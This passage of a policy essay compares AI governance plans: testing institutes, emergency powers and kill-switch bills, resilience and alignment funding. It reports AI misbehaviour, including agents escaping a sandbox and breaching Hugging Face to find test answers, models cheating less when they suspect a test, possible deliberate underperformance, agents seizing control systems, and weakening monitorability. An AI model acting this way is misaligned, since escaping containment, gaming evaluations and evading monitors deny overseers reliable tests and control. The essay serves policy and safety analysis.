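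CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a much weaker position. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts at about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in since.

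Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, roughly the UK institute's budget, and 184 staff. At the same cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. Fist and colleagues think a coordinated response to automated AI research would need substantially more than $84 million.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Partners still publish some related work. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

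Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Supporters think closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But Fist and colleagues asked for both autonomy and access to senior officials, which they considered more important than size. CAISI has gained the access but isn't clearly more independent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill to write CAISI into law. The bill might make CAISI's position more secure.

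### What each camp wants to learn

Supporters of a halt need evidence that will convince leaders of the danger, and a warning from a government's own testers would be harder to dismiss than one from a nonprofit. Once a halt was in force, inspectors could check compliance with the limits on computing power without testing any models. Tests would still help show whether better algorithms had made smaller models dangerous.

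Plan A relies on tests more heavily because the United States and China would both have to trust the measurements behind their shared limit. A purely American testing body, however well funded, could not provide measurements that both countries trust.

Fist and colleagues propose a less drastic trigger. CAISI would publish guidelines that set thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems doing AI research. If a system crossed one, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power from automating AI research to work on safety, on society's defences and on spreading existing AI.

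People who want their country to win an AI race need to know how far ahead it is and which models and discoveries most need protection. CAISI could advise on export controls, as Fist and colleagues propose, and the intelligence agencies could track foreign spying on US companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in how AI performs in real use. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they think the scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do the corresponding jobs. A regulator who shared their view would give more weight to a system's record in hospitals than to its medical exam results. Both camps in the essay also think governments can help coordinate defences that someone other than an AI company has to put in place. Fist and colleagues propose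 that CAISI support this by supplying evaluations to the agencies responsible for public health, cybersecurity and finance.

CAISI doesn't have enough funding to do all of these things, and what it chooses to do will help some plans more than others. The testing scheme that President Trump ordered in 2026 concentrates on how well AI models can hack. That is useful to a government in an AI race and to people defending computer networks, but it reveals little about alignment.

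### Where the agreement ends

Testing remains largely voluntary in both countries. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Under the American scheme, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials devise a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

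In September Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Governments can start voluntary schemes quickly, and companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But reckless companies, which most need testing, can decline to take part.

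The plans also differ over who should see the results. The rivals' joint essay calls for safety-relevant evaluation results to reach the public quickly, while US practice has become more secretive. Examples include CAISI's silence, the classified benchmark and the White House's testing framework, which was finalised in August but had not been released when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on it in September.

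Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not rely on money from the developers they would assess, check the evaluation standards. Their staff already have the clearances and facilities for classified work.

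Neither AISI nor CAISI can block the release of a model that fails a test. A halt would require this power, and Plan A would need it for any system above the agreed limit. The White House prefers to leave the decision to companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate particular uses of AI than restrict who may build it. A veto over public release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with those models.

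### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently, which a car in a crash test cannot do. This makes the model's good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published new results on this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had written in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

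The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 suspected it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or changed its behaviour as a result. The figure also does not show how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work, which affects how well tests predict its behaviour there. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it does not suspect a test, and only then. If it suspects one in 96% of both tests and real tasks, it will misbehave in 4% of each, and the tests will be accurate. If it suspects one in 96% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 95% of real tasks, and the tests will greatly underestimate the problem.

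A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to behave differently in one. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that tendency. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

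In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced alongside Mythos 5.2, tasks with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording most likely to show an effect, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Still, the results show that a model's awareness of testing can change its behaviour, and that this effect can appear from one version to the next.

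Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers studied the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being in a test.

Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence even if the model suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to rerun the July exercise, which had involved real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model appeared to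 believe that nothing was real.

Tests of ability have a similar asymmetry. A model that completes a difficult hacking exercise can hack, but one that fails may be either incapable or deliberately underperforming. Government tests are therefore better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than to certifying that it is safe. That is enough for someone looking for reasons to stop, but Plan A would also need tests to show when it was safe to raise the limit.

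One remedy is to monitor models in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and researchers helped expose it by measuring exhaust on the road. Monitoring an AI model at work is the nearest equivalent, but this is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

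### How testing could do harm

If a government announces that a model has passed its tests, people may trust the model too much. Testers can look for only some of the possible dangers, and a model that detects the tests may pass by behaving differently than it would in ordinary use. Officials could reduce misplaced trust by reporting what they tested and what they found, without giving an overall verdict. They could also report how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

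Testers may also become too sympathetic to the companies they rely on for access. Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts to support the companies' safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. These staff would hear about risky projects earlier, but they might find it harder to criticise the company they work in. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may want competent testers, but it may also prefer a friendly agency to a strict regulator.

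The July incident suggests that a testing body can depend on voluntary access and still publish unwelcome findings, since AISI published a report that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. CAISI's independence is harder to judge because it publishes so little. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry.

Marsh accepts that bringing more AI talent into the federal government could do more harm than good, by making bad regulation more likely or by helping the president take sole control of the AI industry. He calls this a "minor negative point" because he considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and thinks much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret, which better-informed officials might detect.

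The second reason is the stronger one. Resistance to coups does little to prevent milder abuses, such as using test results to reward friendly companies and punish others. The American scheme makes such abuses possible because its threshold is classified and it has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Marsh's proposed committee would be a useful check because it would give members of both parties access to the same information as the president's staff.

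Better information could also start a race. Marsh hopes that officials who understand AI will be more willing to prepare for its dangers, but they might instead decide that their country has to build superintelligence first. Keeping officials uninformed would do little to prevent this, because companies can tell them about the military advantages of their models without CAISI's help. Independent testers could at least report the models' failures as well.

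Most of these harms depend more on who receives the results than on how large the agency is. An agency with $84 million a year that published most of its findings and answered to Congress would be useful under any of the plans, including one that assumes AI is a normal technology. If the same agency reported only to the White House, it would mainly serve whichever plan the president preferred.

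## Preparing for AI emergencies

A warning from a testing agency is useful only if somebody can act on it. Emergency response has five stages: detecting that something is wrong, assessing what it is and how serious, having the authority to intervene, containing the harm, and recovering from the damage. If detection fails, good preparation for the other stages can be useless, as happened in July 2026.

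### The breach of Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

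OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

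Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, which it found and analysed largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the next day that the company was connected to the attack. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters report, writes that the FBI had learned of the breach long before OpenAI realised what had happened.

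For a week after the intrusion ended, the only people who knew about the attack had no way to turn off the model responsible for it. Stopping the model then took more time. OpenAI halted the hacking tests on 20 July and all work with the main model by 25 July, and it shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

OpenAI attributes the breach to a rare combination of events. That explanation is hard to reconcile with LawAI's (2026) list of serious containment failures, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI all announced within a few weeks of one another.

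| Stage | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Company monitoring; victims' own security teams | Reliable monitoring of unreleased models; a way to connect alerts at different companies |
| Assessment | Company responders; government testers; outside reviews after the event | Independent experts who can examine an internal model within hours |
| Authority | Companies' control of their own models; export controls; criminal law | An explicit US power to order a shutdown |
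| Containment | Companies can stop their models and cut off users | A way to recall stolen or openly released copies |
| Recovery | Backups; rebuilding of damaged systems | Tested fallbacks for organisations that depend on a model |

Assessing an emergency can be difficult even when there has been no attack. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that a series of outages in November affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. US officials had to investigate before they could rule out a cyberattack or a coordinated operation by a foreign state.

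### Reports, red lines and exercises

Incident reporting is meant to inform people outside the company about an incident. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether each one involved internal use. Some states already require incident reporting. An agency that received reports from many companies could connect an unexplained attack at one with an unexplained alert at another.

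But a reporting deadline that starts when a company understands what has happened would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company publicly disclosed the incident. To be useful, the duty would have to cover near misses. If OpenAI had reported the 27 June alert within 72 hours, officials would have known about it 11 days before the intrusion began. But OpenAI says all leading models sometimes cheat at their tasks, so officials would also have received many minor reports. An agency as small as CAISI would struggle to sort them.

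A red line is a condition under which someone has promised to act. Fist and colleagues want CAISI's guidelines to include "if-then" commitments, in which a given level of capability or risk triggers a safeguard or a decision about release. For example, a company could commit to stopping any test in which an agent gains internet access it should not have. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped some of its work in May, and the on-call staff would have had less to decide in June.

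OpenAI points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to draw the line between ingenuity and misbehaviour during training. If a rule against misbehaviour stopped too many harmless runs, engineers would find ways round it. Compliance with red lines between countries would also be hard to verify. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. Each government would then at least know what the other would regard as an emergency.

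Exercises are the cheapest of these measures. Players receive information in the order that real responders would, and have to decide what to do before they have all of it. The Hugging Face breach would make a good scenario. One team could receive OpenAI's June alert and another the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the organisers could time how long the teams took to contact each other. Legislators could take part too. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes a group of 26 House members that plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief Congress after AI incidents.

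### The House kill switch bill

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the House that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down an AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a system only if its training used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. DHS would review these definitions every year.

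Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, suspend particular users and shut the system down completely. They would have 15 days to report any of the following:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
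- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, DHS could order a proportionate response once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model weights and records, and DHS would check that it had complied. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, about 15 times what the smallest covered company would earn from its system on an average day.

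The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in a test, and the main model was unreleased. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company, but an unreleased model would still earn too little to qualify. The published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered its role in the breach, which may explain the gap. Congress could close the gap by covering internal models and escapes from tests.

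In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended in January. According to Giella, the Senate had blocked a similar bill from Republican John Kennedy in September. Shortly before that, Senator Mark Warner had told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

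The executive branch can already restrict access to AI models through export controls, a cruder tool than those in the House bill. In June the Commerce Department used them to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The House bill asks DHS to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version. These steps matter to businesses that depend on a model and would otherwise lose it without notice.

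### MIRI's off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, uses "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. The halt is meant to be worldwide because shutting down one model leaves its developer's competitors free to train a better one. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

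The agenda separates three tasks. Governments would first need to deal with urgent threats, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They might then need a pause of months or years, and finally a long moratorium. The House bill covers part of the first task within one country. The other two would require a treaty and many of the measures described in earlier sections, including chip tracking, inspections and verification. MIRI's team acknowledges that plans for an off switch do not yet have a concrete goal, and it lists the switch's detailed design among its many open research questions.

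Building an off switch would not commit anyone to using it, so MIRI's *Summary* presents it as a measure that people could support without agreeing that a halt is necessary. The *Summary* argues that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wants to.

### One incident, several conclusions

MIRI thinks an AI disaster could be a warning shot that persuades governments to use the off switch. The United States might pause alone if it were confident that rivals' systems were not yet a threat, and use its pause as leverage for a global one. Governments would then use the time to prepare a long moratorium. A supporter of a national project could instead conclude from the same disaster that if a private company cannot contain its own models, the state should take over its laboratories, guard them properly, and continue the research.

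Supporters of diffusion could reply that the Hugging Face breach was a security failure with ordinary remedies. Hugging Face used AI to help contain the attack. OpenAI later ran the monitoring system from its commercial products, which it had not been using in its tests, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI's remedies include stronger isolation, more monitoring and better alignment training, and it urges other organisations to adopt more AI for defence.

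These readings rely on different facts about the breach, all of them true. Later evidence could help decide between the readings. The case for ordinary defences would be stronger if companies monitored their internal models properly and escapes became rare, while the case for stopping would be stronger if models learned to evade the new monitoring. But leaders in an emergency won't have months to wait for that evidence, and will probably choose from whatever measures are ready. IFP worries that an unprepared government under public pressure would turn to something draconian, such as a ban on AI data centres.

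### Whether an off switch is neutral

The option to halt AI can change people's behaviour even if nobody uses it. Companies might take greater risks if they expected a government to stop them in time. Rival states might hide chips before an off switch was finished. Whoever controlled the switch would gain bargaining power over everyone who relied on AI.

The House bill shows how an official could misuse even a limited off switch. Its definition of lost control includes any system that pursues an unintended goal outside testing. Since models commonly find unintended ways to complete their tasks, DHS could plausibly find a covered incident at almost any large AI company. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Department of War was with Anthropic earlier in 2026, could take that developer's products off the market while the appeal was pending. The bill does require a report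 to Congress and allow judicial review, but no outside court would oversee a global off switch unless its founders created one. MIRI's team argues that joint control and equal obligations would limit abuse. Yet in its own comparison of strategies, it rates the risk of a harmful political order becoming permanent as medium under an off switch and halt, the same as under light regulation.

False alarms are a problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an automatic trigger checks for danger once a day, catches 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on one ordinary day in a thousand. If there is one real emergency in ten years, the trigger will cause between three and four false shutdowns for each genuine one. If human reviewers rejected 95% of false alarms and confirmed 90% of real ones, only about one shutdown in six would be a mistake. But the government would then miss about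 11% of emergencies, and the review would take time.

Shutdown mechanisms could also be attacked. OpenAI warns companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them, and the agents in its tests repeatedly gained administrator access to such systems. A shutdown mechanism on the same network could therefore fail against the models that most needed stopping. A hostile government that broke into the mechanism could disable every hospital or bank that relied on AI. Switches that physically cut the power would be harder to hack, but they would also stop harmless work in the same building.

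In a more basic objection, quoted by Giella, Bill Gates says that AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that policymakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown power. The agents in the July breach did take over computers, but OpenAI was able to stop them once it knew what they were doing, so Gates is right that better monitoring would have helped more than a new shutdown power. But waiting to create that power is risky, because legislators would have little time to do so after models began to resist being shut down.

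A company's tested ability to stop its own models, including unreleased ones, is nearly neutral between rival plans. Every plan needs companies to control what they build, and regular drills would show whether they can. A global off switch is less neutral because it makes a halt much easier, which favours the people who expect to need one. They may be right that a halt will be needed, but others have reason to ask who would control the switch.

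### Resilience

Society can also prepare by making itself harder to hurt. This approach doesn't depend on anyone recognising an emergency in time, and it would be useful even if AI never caused one. IFP recommends investing in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It would assign cybersecurity to the National Security Agency, CAISI, the federal cybersecurity agency and the national cyber director, and biosecurity to Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

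Much of cybersecurity is patching, or repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. AI can speed up finding a flaw and writing the repair, but people still have to test and install it, often on old equipment that a hospital or water company cannot easily switch off. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, compared with every seven for software development. At that rate they would grow more than fivefold in a year, which is a short time for a utility to replace an outdated system. Public money may therefore do more good if spent on installing repairs than on finding more flaws. Ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws, so the spending would be worthwhile even if no AI disaster occurred.

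Biological defences work at several points. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens. Screening works poorly if buyers can go to a supplier that does not screen, which is a good reason to require it by law. It may also miss new designs. IFP cites research in which available AI models designed working viral genomes, and in which models did much better than human virologists at solving laboratory problems. If screening fails, health agencies can gain time to respond by looking for unfamiliar pathogens in hospital samples and sewage. Stockpiles of masks, drugs and other supplies protect people while scientists develop a vaccine. Natural epidemics alone would justify much of this work, as specialists argued well before COVID-19.

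Resilience measures have few obvious risks, though an agency that collected unrepaired software flaws would be an attractive target for thieves. The main limitation is that these measures may not be enough, as MIRI argues about biological weapons, and no stockpile would contain a misaligned superintelligence. Even supporters of a halt have reason to want good defences because, as MIRI's team notes, an emergency could prompt serious efforts to stop AI development only if humanity survived it.

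## Funding alignment research

Alignment research aims to keep developers from building misaligned AI systems, while emergency powers and resilience limit the damage such systems can do. All the plans compared earlier support alignment research. A halt and Plan A could not end well without it, but it is not one of the three main parts of the deterrence plan from Hendrycks and colleagues. Supporters of different plans also expect different things from the research, so a grant that helps one plan may do little for another.

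### What each plan needs from the research

Supporters of a halt think alignment research must succeed before development can restart. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for a years-long record of success and for researchers to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to carry the work forward. Scher and colleagues think the field is far from this point because developers have yet to solve much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks.

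The halt would also restrict the research itself. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and would treat a new algorithm as evidence of forbidden work. Someone who invented a safer way to train models would presumably need special permission to try it at that scale.

Under Plan A, AI systems would do most of the research. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says developers would first build strong safeguards around systems they did not yet trust. They would then use better data, redesigned training and a better understanding of models' internal workings to produce expert-level systems that were honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation. Vast numbers of these systems would work on alignment and eventually design AI that people could reliably understand or even prove safe. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone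 would probably need more than a decade. But a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each calendar year and might finish in a few years.

Kokotajlo considers a pause of a few months far too short. Since a misaligned system might behave well until it no longer needed to, developers could not rely on testing it and fixing the problems they found. They might also have to abandon training runs and start again several times, and safer methods might be slower.

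The race plan left little extra time for alignment research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) thought that a lead of one or two years over China would allow perhaps six extra months of it during an intelligence explosion, while a lead of one or two months would allow none. He expected fairly simple experiments to do part of the work and millions of automated researchers to do the rest.

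The AI Futures Project has published a rough draft of what a responsible company could do with a lead of one to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would keep developing AI until its systems could automate both AI research and safety work. It would then pause, spend most of its lead on making those systems trustworthy, and hand the rest of the job to them. The summary describes misaligned AI takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan".

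The US government's Action Plan would have the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead federal research on understanding AI models, controlling them, and making them harder to attack. The recommendation includes no budget and does not mention superintelligence. Research that made today's systems dependable would satisfy it, even if the methods failed on much more capable systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have practical reliability in mind. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs but doubt that it can prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information to show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and browser protections are better defences against fraud. They regard deception by AI models as an important engineering problem rather than a looming catastrophe.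 They want more funding for research on risks, especially for neglected questions about how people use AI, such as how criminals employ it.

### Money, people and access

The spending figures are incomplete, and most do not separate alignment from other work. The UK's AISI has a budget of roughly $84 million a year and CAISI has $10 million, but these sums also cover testing and security. Google DeepMind's declared spending for 2024 was £1.3 billion, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. That figure cannot be used to estimate the safety budget because it covers the whole laboratory and leaves out most of its costs, including the computing power for its Gemini models. None of these figures includes philanthropic grants.

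US companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres. The two government institutes' combined budgets would be less than 0.05% of even $200 billion. The comparison is rough because data centres also serve customers and companies fund their own safety research.

The estimated gap in staff is smaller. In July 2026 Todd estimated that thousands of people were working full-time on his list of priorities, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed up AI. His list includes pandemic defence and diplomacy as well as alignment, so the number of alignment researchers must be lower.

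More money might not produce proportionately more research. Todd thinks engineering and operations are quickly becoming the bottleneck, because the field has more and more concrete projects that need people to build and run them. He also wants safety researchers to secure capital, computing power and access to models that they could use at very short notice if AI progress began to accelerate. *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists several practical reasons automated research could fail even if the AI systems were trustworthy, including scarce data, too little time and too little investment in computing power and staff.

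Access to models may be the hardest of these to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. Even a university team with a large grant might then have to study older or smaller models. Open release would solve this but create the dangers that most of the other plans are meant to avoid. Plan A would publish the research and, as a member of the AI Futures Project explains, give many people years of access to roughly human-level systems.

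Companies can change their priorities too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team that would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the pledge at the time as a serious commitment but was deeply sceptical of the technical plan. OpenAI has since disbanded the team. Plan A would not automatically fix the incentives either. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 argues that too little thought went into rewarding safety research, given that the whole plan depends on solving alignment.

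### Different programmes under one name

The joint essay in Asterisk gives four examples of alignment research that both camps support:

- Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a model produce its behaviour.
- Chain-of-thought monitorability concerns whether the reasoning that a model writes out is a reliable guide to what it will do.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
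- The science of generalisation examines how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

A government could fund all four without upsetting either camp, but it would have to decide how much to spend on each and what results to ask for. Monitors that catch most misbehaviour in deployed products would be useful to a hospital or a bank, and that may be enough if AI is a normal technology. Supporters of a halt need good reason to believe that a method will work on a system nobody has built yet, because they don't expect a second chance if it fails.

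The sharpest disagreement concerns automated alignment research, which is central to Plan A and to Aschenbrenner's race. Scher and colleagues accept that it might work if companies became much more cautious, but they argue that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more likely to cause a catastrophe if they are misaligned. Researchers would also need good evidence that the systems were either trustworthy or safely contained while they worked. Someone who shares these doubts could support a large budget for alignment but oppose spending most of it on automated research.

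Some alignment questions are not technical, and DARPA is unlikely to settle them. Plan A, as Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, includes a long debate about which values aligned systems should have and how far they should obey governments.

### Two findings from 2026

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves behaved in fictional ones. Misbehaviour on one test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' behaviour on the test but not in separate audits.

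The last result suggests that funding research by its test scores is risky, because a team could report a large improvement after teaching a model little more than how to handle one kind of question. The more general training looks better, but evidence from older models gives only limited support for relying on it in systems that are more capable and more likely to classify a situation as a possible test.

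Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May finding, in which some training also failed to carry over. Together, they suggest that developers can sometimes get good behaviour to spread to new situations but cannot yet rely on it.

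The team had hoped to explain neural networks fully, but that has proved difficult, so it is moving towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its products, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

An 18-month horizon makes sense for a company that expects very capable systems soon. It suits the race and diffusion plans, which need methods that work on the next few models. It is less useful for a halt, or for the last stage of Plan A, in which people would have systems they could understand thoroughly. If other companies choose similar horizons, governments and philanthropists could do more good by funding longer-term research than by adding to what companies already fund.

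### When safety research speeds up AI

Aschenbrenner describes how safety research helped create the industry it was meant to make safe. Early language models had extensive knowledge but usually answered with something like random internet text. Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the good ones. The method taught models to follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, and was key to ChatGPT's success. Aschenbrenner thinks it will fail on superhuman systems because people cannot rate work they do not understand.

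Whether such research helps depends on how much it speeds up alignment and how much it speeds up superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and alignment will take ten, a gap of five years. A programme that cut these times to four and a half years and eight would narrow the gap to three and a half. One that cut them to three and a half years and nine would widen it to five and a half, even though alignment would arrive a year sooner. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but a funder can still ask whether a project would improve safety more than it would increase sales.

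Automated alignment research is especially exposed to this problem, because a system that can do it can probably do other AI research too. The roadmap aims to make AI systems better at safety work relative to their general abilities, but according to the summary, many of the necessary improvements might be harmful overall because they would also raise other abilities. Progress on alignment may also depend on conceptual arguments that are hard to check. If AI systems learn to write and test code long before they can judge such arguments, they will greatly accelerate AI development before they are much use for alignment.

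This objection applies less to research that looks for failures in existing models, and hardly at all if change is gradual, because a more useful and reliable model is then simply a better product. It is most serious for people who expect an intelligence explosion soon, some of whom are relying on automated research to get through it.

### Progress as an excuse to continue

Developers can also take good results as a reason to continue when they should stop. Suppose experts give a new alignment method a 30% chance of working on superintelligence, and a method that will work passes the available tests 95% of the time. If a method that will fail passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance of success to about 80%. But if failures are easy to miss and such a method passes 60% of the time, a pass raises it to only about 40%. A company that wanted to continue would have a reason to prefer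 the first estimate.

Funding more of the same research would not remove this danger, because it could produce more methods that pass weak tests. Funders could pay separate teams to look for hidden failures, and governments could decide before the results arrive what evidence would justify building a more capable system. The developer should not be the only judge of whether the evidence is good enough.

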